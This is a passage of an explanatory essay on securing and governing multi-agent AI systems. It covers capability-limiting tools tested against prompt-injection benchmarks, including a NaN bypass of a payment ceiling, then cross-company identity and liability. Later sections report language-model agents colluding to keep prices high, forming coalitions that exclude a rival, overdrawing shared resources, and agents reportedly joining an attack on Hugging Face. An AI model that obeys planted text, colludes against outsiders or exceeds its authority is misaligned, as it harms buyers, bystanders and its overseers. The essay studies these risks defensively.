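The breakfast would have brought the total to exactly 300, so this limit is stricter than Alice wanted. A budget of two calls would allow the breakfast, but it would also allow two payments of 300. Alice's forwarder from the earlier shopping example avoids both problems by subtracting each payment from a single allowance.

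The delegation rule also compares each child agent only with its parent. If the travel agent could give two booking agents one payment each, they could spend 600 between them without either breaking the rule. To prevent this, the gateway would have to charge both payments to the travel agent's budget.

The hotel's account number must also come from a trusted source. Alice didn't know it when she made her request, so whoever writes the policy must decide in advance which sources to trust, for example the booking site's payment details but not its reviews.

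*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests delaying some of these decisions. In its travel example, a hotel agent starts with a token that lets it hold a room. Once the user has approved the whole plan and the hotel to be paid is known, the travel agent revokes that token and issues one that permits spending and specifies the amount more precisely.

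Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that try to cause direct harm or steal data. The table compares agents without and with AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Fall in task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
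| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

The last column corresponds to three and seven of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and to six and three of the 51 ordinary tasks that Suresh and Gao wrote for InjecAgent. They ran each test only once, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only tried to make the agent say something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others changed a detail that the policy didn't protect, or inserted a value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

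AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused request. The agent loses its write access after two refusals, when the score is 0.39, and AgentCap suspends it after three. This contains a hijacked agent, but it also lets attackers disable an honest one by provoking three refused requests. Recovery is slow because each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The example payment policy requires a score of at least 0.8, so after a single refusal the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again.

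### Fitting access to the task

Whoever writes AgentCap's policy has to anticipate what an agent will need. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes determining those needs for each task with a system called IntentCap. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs into spreadsheets and report an issue in a named code repository. The PDFs should determine what goes into the spreadsheets, but hidden text in the PDFs must not change the repository.

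A language model drafts a capability for the task, and an ordinary program decides whether to accept it. Each field in the draft must come from one specific source. For example, the repository's name must come from the user's request, while the values in the tables must come from the tools' output. The draft can't include anything beyond what the user authorised. This lets the model help work out which access a task needs without being able to grant itself more.

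Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 recorded security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap allowed no unsafe ones. When they treated all the sources as equally trusted, IntentCap allowed 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a live agent using IntentCap.

Access can also outlast the need for it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that adds a timeout setting to one file and briefly needs to edit a second. His system, Portico, lets the agent request the second file if a contract written beforehand allows it, then withdraws the access once the tests pass. Rees worried that owners would have to plan for revocation when they first granted access, and Portico builds that planning into every temporary grant. Portico relies on events such as a test run that Portico itself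 started, so the agent can't keep its access by claiming that it is still working or end the task by claiming that it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that never withdrew access. Both completed all ten runs of one test. Portico blocked every later attempt by the agent to reuse its old access, while the other version allowed them all.

Portico's limits also kept the agent from finishing some tasks. In a set of 185 coding runs, many of which needed extra access, the agent completed 161 with Portico and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. It completed 21% when it couldn't request more than its initial access. In another test, on real software projects, the agent completed all 42 tasks when it kept its access throughout, but only 31 with Portico, where some contracts withdrew access too early.

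Both systems check actions while the agent works. TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, does much of the checking earlier. The agent writes its actions as a program in a restricted version of the language Scala. Before the program runs, the compiler works out which capabilities each part could use and rejects any part that exceeds its limits.

TACIT keeps secret data in a wrapper, and the compiler lets code process that data only if the code holds no capabilities. Lisa's agent could write code that sorts her wrapped list of card numbers, but the compiler would reject any version that also emailed the list or saved it to a file. This resembles Ned's safe compilation service, applied automatically to every program the agent writes. The sorted list stays wrapped, so Lisa can read it but the agent can't.

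Odersky and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 in 131 trials each, including some in which the user asked for secrets directly. Neither model leaked any secrets when wrapped in TACIT. Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in 1.5% of trials and MiniMax in 8.4%. Both models also completed more of their ordinary tasks with the wrapper.

TACIT did less well on some other tasks. Using o4-mini, it completed 53% of AgentDojo's office tasks, while CaMeL completed 81%. In tests of customer service agents, however, three models did slightly better writing Scala than calling tools in the usual way. The guarantee doesn't cover timing signals or outside programs the agent starts, and it can't ensure that the agent's answer is correct.

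### Choosing tools is not authorising calls

Developers often limit an agent by choosing which tools it can use. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that this leaves the most important decision to the model. He examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used families of software for building agents, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let developers restrict the available tools, but by default none checked the details of each call against a policy and refused calls that failed.

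A refund tool, for example, might check that the amount is a number and the account number has the right format. A request to pay an attacker's account would pass both checks. If planted text gets the model to enter that account, the software uses the company's authority to pay the attacker, and the agent has become a confused deputy.

Mellafe Zuvic used LangChain and a simulated payment service to show that an unauthorised call could change the account that received a merchant's money. His program, ScopeGate, then blocked the same call because the new account wasn't on a list the operator had approved. Developers can add such checks themselves, and he doesn't claim to have found a flaw in any live service.

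*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) extends the distinction to agents that write their own tools. In this design, a new tool can let an agent request more things, but it gives the agent no more authority over existing resources.

By this standard, AgentCap and IntentCap authorise calls, because they check details such as the recipient. CaMeL does so only when its policy checks are on, and its banking results halved with them on. Portico can limit an agent to one file, but that limit doesn't prevent a bad edit to the file. TACIT controls where secrets can go, but Odersky and colleagues leave additional task-specific checks to future work. A TACIT agent with permission to make payments could still pay the wrong person unless the developer had restricted the payment tool.

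### Where the limits can fail

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and look for a way round it. AgentCap with GPT-5.4 stopped all 949 attacks in AgentDojo. Attacks' true success rate would probably be below about 0.3% if those were a random sample of future attacks, but attackers don't choose their methods at random. A fixed rule with a flaw may stop every attack in a benchmark and still fail every time against an attacker who knows about the flaw.

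An early version of ScopeGate had such a hole. It checked whether a payment was above the ceiling, but the special value NaN ("not a number") is never above anything, so it passed. The corrected version requires an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic then let another language model attack ScopeGate 40 times and gave it the reason for each refusal. The attacking model made 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. This is better evidence than a fixed list of attacks, but a short test with one attacking model can't rule out other holes.

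The policies may also be wrong. Progent, another system that limits tool use, has the agent's own model write its policies. In Suresh and Gao's comparison using GPT-4o, agents completed 68% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with Progent and 78% with AgentCap's handwritten policies, and Progent let more attacks through. Its policies often blocked legitimate details that the model hadn't anticipated.

Mellafe Zuvic has a more basic objection to letting a model set its own limits: text that corrupts the model's actions can corrupt its policy too. IntentCap partly avoids this problem because its model can only narrow what the user authorised, but someone must still identify that authorisation correctly.

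People make mistakes as well. Suresh and Gao's policy checker found that two rules in a customer service policy conflicted, so nobody could get permission to delete a customer's record. That mistake only blocks work, but if a contract for Portico wrongly includes a sensitive file, Portico will let the agent use it.

Writing these rules takes work. TACIT needs about 1,000 lines of shared code, written once, and a few hundred more for each new area of work. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts for Portico take to write or review. Asking users to approve each risky action avoids some of this work, but Odersky and colleagues note that people tire of the requests and start to ignore them. In Zhang's design, a user's approval can't make up for a missing capability, so a careless approval at least can't let an agent exceed its existing limits.

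Even a perfect policy cannot prevent the harm an agent can do within its authority. The limit of 300 protects the rest of Alice's money, but the booking agent could still spend the 300 on a terrible hotel, perhaps because a planted review recommended it. If the hotel's payment details were genuine, the booking would pass every check in the table.

Narrower access helps when a task has separable parts. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent summarises a confidential contract and asks another agent to format the summary. The second agent's capability covers only formatting and can rule out emailing or uploading the text. But that agent could still change a figure in the summary, because it needs edit access to format the text.

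## What changes when the agents belong to different organisations?

Most of the access limits described so far need somebody who can enforce them on every agent. AgentCap's gateway can trace a payment back through a chain of delegations because all the agents work under one policy engine. Suppose Alice runs a clinic, and her purchasing agent orders 500 doses of a vaccine from an agent at Bob's wholesale company. The order costs 9,000, and the doses spoil if they get warm. Bob's agent hires an agent at Carol's haulage company to deliver them.

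These companies have no common security kernel. Alice's gateway can stop her agent from sending Bob a list of patients, but once Bob's agent has the delivery address, Bob's software controls who else gets it. Each company keeps its own log, so if the doses arrive warm, Alice can look up her order but not the messages between Bob's agent and Carol's. Their policies may also conflict. Bob might let his agent hire the cheapest carrier, while Alice would insist on a refrigerated van. If Alice notices a problem, she can switch off her own agent but can't stop Carol's van.

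Shared rules can restore some of this control. Reid and colleagues compare the problem to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. The flight is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Companies have already automated parts of chains like Alice's. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers for freight companies such as DHL. But people still negotiate for most of the suppliers and carriers, so there is little experience yet with chains in which every party is an agent.

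### Which safeguards need the other side's help?

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote the fullest guide to this problem, a report for the Australian government, in August 2026. They reviewed research and consulted people in industry. For each kind of failure, they describe the conditions that make it likely, list measures that could prevent it or limit the harm, and identify who could take each measure. They don't recommend particular measures, because the right choice depends on the stakes and the cost.

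Agents can interact in three situations: one organisation governs all of them, several organisations accept common rules, or the agents meet in the open with no shared rules. The weakest arrangement between any two interacting agents decides which situation applies. Alice may have a careful contract with Bob, but if Bob's agent found Carol's agent online this morning, part of Alice's order depends on a stranger. A company can also end up in the open by accident, for example when a customer sends an AI agent to a chat service built for people.

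Several failures become more likely when agents belong to different companies. For example, two agents may use the same word differently. Alice's agent may enter "Friday" as the deadline for arrival at the clinic, while Bob's agent reads it as the deadline for departure from the warehouse. Automatic checks don't catch the mismatch because the message has the right format.

An agent's authority can also go out of date. In one of the report's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Inside one company, somebody could simply cancel the order, but a seller at another company may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through a dispute process that works at human speed.

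The other side may even get an agent to communicate outside the agreed system. The security company Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot through it.

The table applies the report's measures to Alice's order:

| Problem | What Alice can do alone | What needs Bob's or Carol's help |
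|---|---|---|
| Different meanings | Have her agent ask when a term is unclear | Agree on definitions and on who settles disputes |
| An unauthorised deal | Require a person to approve large orders | Have both agents restate the terms first, and allow time to cancel |
| Leaked data | Keep each partner's data separate and filter outgoing messages | Map where data goes and agree on a joint response to leaks |
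| Missing records | Log her own agent's actions | Sign each company's records and link them through a shared identity system |
| Untested combinations | Test her agent against simulated partners | Test the real agents together |

Alice can do a lot by herself to limit what she might lose. For example, she can give her agent placeholders instead of real names and addresses, and have a separate program fill in only the details that each recipient is allowed to have. But she needs Bob's cooperation to find out what happened inside his company or to reverse it. Even if he provides signed records, the signature only commits him to his account of events and doesn't show that the account is true.

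If Bob refuses to help, Reid and colleagues suggest treating his agent as potentially hostile and giving Alice's agent a narrow task with few tools. For example, she might let her agent collect quotes but place the orders herself. She then loses some of the flexibility that made an agent useful.

### A call to pause

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, argue for much more caution. They list these unsolved problems:

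- Agents join temporary teams without proper vetting.
- Agents from different owners collude in ways that no single owner can see.
- Agents put their owners' interests ahead of the shared task.
- Agents that learn from each other drift towards goals nobody chose.
- Nobody can trace a piece of information across several companies.
- Requests that look harmless separately add up to a forbidden one.
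- Encryption that keeps results private makes them hard to authenticate.

Ko and colleagues illustrate the sixth problem with a contractor who asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. Together, the two answers reveal that person's salary, though neither does so alone. Ko and colleagues propose a "firewall" model that reads the whole conversation instead of judging each message separately. That could work if one company runs both agents. If a rival instead learns from Bob's agent which vaccines he sold this week and from Carol's agent where she delivered them, a firewall could connect the answers only if Bob and Carol let it read both companies' private messages.

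The last problem is a side effect of protecting privacy. Suppose a patient sends encrypted scans to agents at several cloud companies, which work out a prescription without seeing the unencrypted data. Only the patient can decrypt the result. If the patient then changes the dose before taking the prescription to a pharmacy, none of the companies can tell the pharmacist what the original dose was.

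Ko and colleagues urge the field to pause large-scale deployment until all seven problems have security mechanisms. They compare today's agents to the early internet, whose designers put connection before security and left others to spend decades adding defences. They also propose measuring progress with ratios, such as the share of cross-company messages that are authenticated, and suggest that a system could stop if a ratio fell below a threshold such as 0.9. But an attacker needs only one unauthenticated message, so a score of 0.9 could be excellent for an office-supplies network but useless for a clinic.

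Ko and colleagues show that important defences are missing, but not that every deployment should wait for them. They describe plausible attacks but don't estimate how often these would happen or how much harm they would do. Their condition is also very demanding. They themselves explain that a language model mixes its inputs in a way that destroys any label showing where each came from, so tracing information reliably through several models may remain impossible for a long time. A pause until then would block low-stakes tasks such as ordering paper clips as well as high-stakes ones such as coordinating disaster relief.

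Organisations have continued to deploy agents in the meantime. Mastercard, for example, launched payments by authenticated AI agents in Australia in January 2026. Reid and colleagues leave the decision to each organisation, which should weigh the possible harm and may decide not to deploy an agent. This suits risks that fall on the organisation itself, but it works less well when one company's careless agent can infect its partners' agents, because the company that chose to deploy it doesn't bear all of the harm.

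### Who authorised what?

When Carol's driver arrives, the clinic's entry system needs to know whether to open the loading bay. A chain of digital signatures can provide the evidence. Each party has a private key for signing and a public key that others use to check its signatures. The chain might work like this:

1. Alice signs a statement that lets her agent arrange deliveries to the loading bay this week.
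2. Her agent signs a narrower one that lets Bob's agent arrange a single delivery on Friday.
3. Bob's agent signs a third, which lets Carol's agent send one van between 9:00 and 11:00 and passes on no right to delegate further.
4. The van presents all three. The entry system checks the chain much as AgentCap's gateway does, and opens the door if every link is valid.

The chain covers only authority that began with Alice. Bob pays Carol with his own money, so a separate chain has to show that his agent was allowed to spend it. If the clinic later finds that the wrong van came, the signatures show whose key approved that van, so nobody has to reconstruct the agents' conversations.

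Tobin South and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do. They also suggest turning a user's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that a person can review, though the translation could still be wrong.

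Revoking authority is harder between companies. If Alice cancels her agent's authority, everyone who might check it has to be told. Existing decentralised systems avoid this by making credentials expire quickly. If credentials last an hour, an agent can keep acting for up to an hour after its authority is cancelled, but an agent that negotiates for a week needs 168 credentials.

Alice's agent first has to find Bob's. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol for this purpose in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its provider, its web address, the tasks it offers and how to log in. The provider can sign the card so that others can detect changes. The protocol is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory, reasoning or tools.

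Bob benefits from that secrecy for the same reason Bart wanted to keep his source code private, but it leaves Alice with Lisa's problem. The card may advertise refrigerated delivery, but it is Bob's own description of his service. It doesn't have to include which model his agent runs on, what instructions he gave it, whether it will subcontract the delivery, or how long it will keep Alice's data.

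### What a valid identity does not prove

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key. It doesn't show that the agent is honest or good at its job, that Bob has enough money to pay for a mistake, or that nobody has hijacked the agent with a planted message. If a hijacked agent signs a bad order, the signature is still valid. Like a payment mandate, a valid signature also doesn't show that Alice wanted this order.

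One person may also hold several valid identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found that about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. Someone with that many agents can have them recommend one another to build a false reputation. Linking every agent to a verified person or company would expose this, but someone would have to verify those people and companies.

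Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent. The technical standards for credentials are mature, but no issuer is widely trusted, and a company that sells agents has little reason to vouch for agents it doesn't control. Let's Encrypt certificates show that a website controls its address, but not that the business behind it is honest, so an equally successful issuer for agents would solve only part of Alice's problem.

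### Making somebody pay

Liability can give Alice some assurance even when she can't inspect or control her partners. If Bob must pay for spoiled doses, he has a reason to choose a careful carrier, and she gets her money back if he chooses badly. She may not need to know which agent made the mistake. If Bob's contract promises that the doses will arrive cold, she can claim from him, and he can try to recover the money from Carol.

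Without a contract like that, it can be hard to work out whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

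The law would need two kinds of identity to deal with such cases. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, meaning the group of copies and programs that pursues the same goals. Arbel and colleagues think thick identity matters because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. They compare the problem to identical twins, one of whom always gets blamed for what the other does. Punishment won't deter the guilty twin if she doesn't care about her sister.

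One proposed solution is a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. An agent with the master key could give other agents tokens that grant limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Any action signed with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's own, so the corporation couldn't escape liability by blaming one of its agents.

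Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and a court could take these away from an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the agents in charge of an A-corp to share control only with others whose goals match their own. A-corps that choose badly would waste their resources and go out of business. The survivors would each come to act as a single agent with coherent goals, and nobody would have to decide how many AIs each one contained.

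### When the agent has little to lose

Suppose Carol's agent runs an A-corp and has to choose a van. An ordinary van is 100 cheaper than a refrigerated one, but adds a 2% chance of spoiling the load, a loss of 9,000. On average, that risk costs 0.02 × 9,000 = 180, so an A-corp that has to pay for the whole loss should choose the refrigerated van. But if the A-corp owns only 2,000, it can't lose more than that, so the risk costs it only 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 on average, and the ordinary van saves it money. Liability changes its decision only if it has more than 100/0.02 = 5,000 to lose.

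Arbel and colleagues would by default limit the losses of an A-corp's owners to what they had invested, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still make the owners pay if the owners gave the A-corp too little money for its business or used it to hide fraud. That helps if the owners are solvent and within the court's reach, but Arbel and colleagues warn that some won't be. A minimum capital requirement would be simpler to enforce, though the right minimum depends on how much damage the A-corp could do.

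The threat also works only if the agent's goals outlast a lawsuit. An agent whose only goal is to finish Friday's delivery may not care whether its A-corp goes bankrupt next year. Competition would eventually remove badly run A-corps, but only after they had harmed somebody, and it wouldn't remove those whose harm nobody noticed. No A-corp exists yet, so the proposal rests on an analogy with ordinary companies and on the claim that capable agents will respond to incentives.

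Insurance can cover a loss that the A-corp can't pay. If the insurer can check which van Carol's agent uses, it can charge 180 more for the ordinary van, and the agent will choose the refrigerated one. If it can't check, the premium will be the same for both vans. Alice still gets her money back after a loss, but Carol's agent has no reason to prevent one.

Insurers also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once. If 1,000 carriers each have an independent 2% chance of spoiling a load worth 9,000, an insurer can expect about 20 claims, or 180,000 in total. But if they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, claims could reach 9 million. Using different models may not help enough. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

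### When nobody caused the harm alone

Now suppose the doses leave Bob's warehouse on Friday because his agent misread the deadline. Carol's van drops them outside the closed clinic on Saturday, and they spoil. Alice's agent could have been clearer, Bob's could have asked what the deadline meant, and Carol's could have checked the clinic's opening hours. If each company had its own A-corp, the signatures would show exactly what each one did, but not how much each should pay.

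Sharing the loss equally can leave everyone careless, even though it seems fair. Suppose the accident has a 1% chance of happening, so its average cost is 90 per order, and any of the three could prevent it by spending 50 on an extra check. If they split the loss, each faces an average cost of only 30, so none of them will spend the 50. If the contract makes Bob responsible for the whole loss, he faces an average cost of 90 and will pay for the check.

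Alice, Bob and Carol should therefore decide before the delivery who will pay for an accident, and choose somebody who can prevent it cheaply and afford the loss. A-corps would make such contracts easier to enforce because they can be parties to them. A-corps would do less for a patient who misses a vaccination, since she never agreed to the contracts.

### Standards and official guidance

In 2026, Singapore issued a governance framework for AI agents, and Australia's cyber security agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance on adopting them. Reid and colleagues recommend both for governing single agents, which an organisation needs to do before it can safely connect its agents to anyone else's.

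In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on the security of AI agents. The next month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a concept paper on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. These steps did not impose duties on companies.

Existing law also leaves open which agent it regulates. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that a model will escape human control. Arbel and colleagues object that the law doesn't specify how to attribute an escape when the same model runs as millions of copies. They argue that voluntary use of A-corps won't be enough, and that governments may eventually have to require them for capable agents.

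Competing standards could also cause problems. If Alice's agent uses one company's identity system and Bob's uses another's, somebody has to connect the two, and no organisation has clearly taken on that job. It is also unclear who could stop a failure that spreads through several companies' systems. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but as Reid and colleagues point out, no standards body has brought together the operators who would have to halt their agents at the same time. An operator that halted its agents alone might not know whether it was legally protected from claims by the customers it had cut off.

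## Can cooperation be safe for the partners and harmful to others?

Partners can keep every promise to each other and still harm an outsider, such as a bystander near Rees's robot arm. The assurance Rees wanted protects only the resources of the cooperating agents. It can make harm to others more likely, because partners who can rely on each other can carry out plans that would otherwise fail for lack of trust.

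### A cartel that keeps its promises

Suppose Alice and Bob sell water filters that cost 10 each to make. When they compete, the price is 15, and each sells 10 filters and earns 50. If both charge 20, buyers want only 14 filters, so each sells 7 and earns 70. But if one secretly drops the price to 16, that seller sells 15 filters and earns 90, while the other sells 2 and earns 20.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an unenforceable promise to charge 20 has little credibility, but an enforceable contract can make it credible. Suppose each seller puts a deposit of 30 into an escrow program and forfeits it by charging less than 20. Undercutting now earns 90 − 30 = 60, which is less than the 70 from charging 20, so both keep the price up.

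The buyers pay 5 more for each of the 14 filters they still buy, which costs them 70. They also go without six filters that they valued at between 15 and 20. If those values average 17.5, the buyers lose another 6 × 2.5 = 15. Their total loss is 85 and the sellers' total gain is 40, so the buyers and sellers together are 45 worse off.

Other kinds of assurance would also work for this cartel. If Alice and Bob expect to keep competing for years, whoever undercuts gains 20 once and then loses 20 in every later period, so neither needs a deposit. Tennenholtz's matching programs could hold the price at 20 even in a single period. Courts usually refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, which protects buyers, but an escrow program can pay out without a court.

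### Pricing agents that stop competing

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe collusion as, roughly, secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. AI systems may learn to collude simply because it benefits them, even if their developers didn't intend it.

Hammond and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onward. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Lee notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) that margins in the two-station markets rose only after both stations had adopted the software. These programs were simpler than language models, for which the evidence comes mostly from simulated markets.

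In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. The agents saw their own sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
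|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one built on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that collusion breaks down easily when there are many sellers or when the sellers differ in patience or data. Lee's results are less reassuring. He tested the cheapest model from each of four providers in markets with four sellers. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, four Gemini agents 72%, and four DeepSeek agents 24%. The GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

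Mixing models did not reliably help buyers in Lee's markets. Only the market with one agent from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical agents. All his agents ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

How a company sets up its agent can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Agents that chose one price per period after reading the full price history could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that received summaries, and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 periods, moved towards competition. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss how the rest of the setup affects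 prices.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, let three competing seller agents message each other over ten rounds. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with instructions that favoured long-term returns, and three of five with instructions that also gave the agents a patient personality. None of the instructions mentioned collusion. Five runs for each set of instructions are too few to show which wording is dangerous.

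### Saving a place in the queue

Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents would use a guarantee to shut another agent out. Three agents, A, B and C, needed the same graphics chip under these rules:

- Each agent has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage.
- The first 20 hours on the chip cost $30 each, and the next 24 cost $150 each. A stage must fit entirely within one price period.
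- Each agent starts with $180 and receives $500 after its first stage. Nobody can borrow.
- The queue starts in the order A, B, C, and an agent that finishes a stage goes to the back.
- An agent that has just finished a stage can guarantee one other agent, which moves that agent to the front.

If nobody uses a guarantee, all three complete their first stage in 18 hours. The two cheap hours left are too few for a second stage, which would cost $600 at the higher price, so nobody finishes the job. A and C can do better by guaranteeing each other. If the chip runs their stages in the order A, C, A, C, both finish in exactly the 20 cheap hours. B then cannot afford even its first stage, which now costs $900, because it still has only $180.

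In four of six trials, A guaranteed C after its first stage. It never guaranteed B, but this is only weak evidence of hostility because, as A noted, B was already next in the queue and a guarantee would have changed nothing. In some logs A described C as an ally. In others it said that guaranteeing C would unsettle its competitors without hurting its own position. C later guaranteed A in four trials and B in the other two.

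When guarantees were free, A and C tended to form a coalition that used up the cheap hours and excluded B. When each guarantee cost $80, the order was A, C, A. By then A had finished its job and had no reason to pay for another guarantee, so the coalition broke up and C completed only its first stage. Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures with the fee, but they counted a failure only if some of the agents had used all the cheap hours. Under the stated rules, B was no better off with the fee, because it needed six cheap hours, only four remained, and it still couldn't afford the higher price.

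Six trials can't establish how common this behaviour is, because four out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The agents also never swapped positions, and the rules gave A and C a clear reason to work together. The experiment shows that language-model agents can find such a coalition without being told to look for one, but not how often they would form one in an ordinary queue.

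### Uses that are safe one at a time

Agents can also harm outsiders without forming a coalition. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. Each booking is within the assistant's authority, and a restaurant can absorb one cancellation. If a thousand assistants do the same, people who want to eat out will find every restaurant fully booked, though many tables will stay empty.

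Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles, up to that limit. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. A boat that takes 12 tonnes does no lasting harm if it fishes alone. But if all five take 12, the stock starts the second month at 80 tonnes and the third at 40, which is less than the 60 they want to catch. Someone who checked each boat separately would approve every trip until the fish ran out.

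Each boat may also have a reason to take too much. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units, and if the requests exceeded 20, the server cut everyone's share sharply. If all five request 4, each gets 4. If one requests 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets 2. Yet under this formula, an agent gets the most by requesting 8, whatever the others do. Telling the agents to put the system first reduced the waste but did not eliminate it.

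In a larger test, GovSim, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) extends this work to a shared energy reserve and measures how far agents push it below the level at which it refills fastest. Below that level, each further withdrawal also reduces the supply available later.

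### Protecting people outside the agreement

The most direct remedy is to ask the affected people for consent. This can work when they are few and easy to identify, as with the neighbours of a building site. With many people, at least one refusal becomes likely. If each of 100 people independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only 37%. Requiring consent would also let existing shops veto a new competitor. Requiring compensation instead avoids the veto. Alice and Bob would gain 40 from the cartel but have to pay the filter buyers 85, so they would abandon it. But somebody still has to find the buyers and work out what they lost.

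Another remedy is to limit what agents can do together as well as what each can do alone. A gateway could cap the whole fleet at 50 tonnes, or charge all of a company's agents to one budget. It could also treat agents that can message each other as one agent when deciding what they are allowed to do. AgentCap can stop one agent from both reading private records and sending messages outside the company, but two agents could divide those jobs between them. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents under test joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

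Joint limits require someone who can see what all the agents are doing, which is difficult when the agents belong to different companies. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and many more groups of three or more. A fixed share for each agent is simpler to enforce but wastes capacity. If each agent on the shared server could use only 4 units, the one making videos might run short while the one handling speech left half its share unused.

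Competition law forbids many cartels, but as Lee points out, it generally applies only when sellers have made an agreement. Agents that arrive at high prices by watching each other may not have made one. Regulators can instead target the conditions that make collusion easier. The US Department of Justice focused on information-sharing in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues see support for that approach in their results, where unequal data reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. However, they restricted only one seller's data, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a rule restricted everyone's. Sellers also use information about rivals to undercut them, so hiding prices could hurt buyers.

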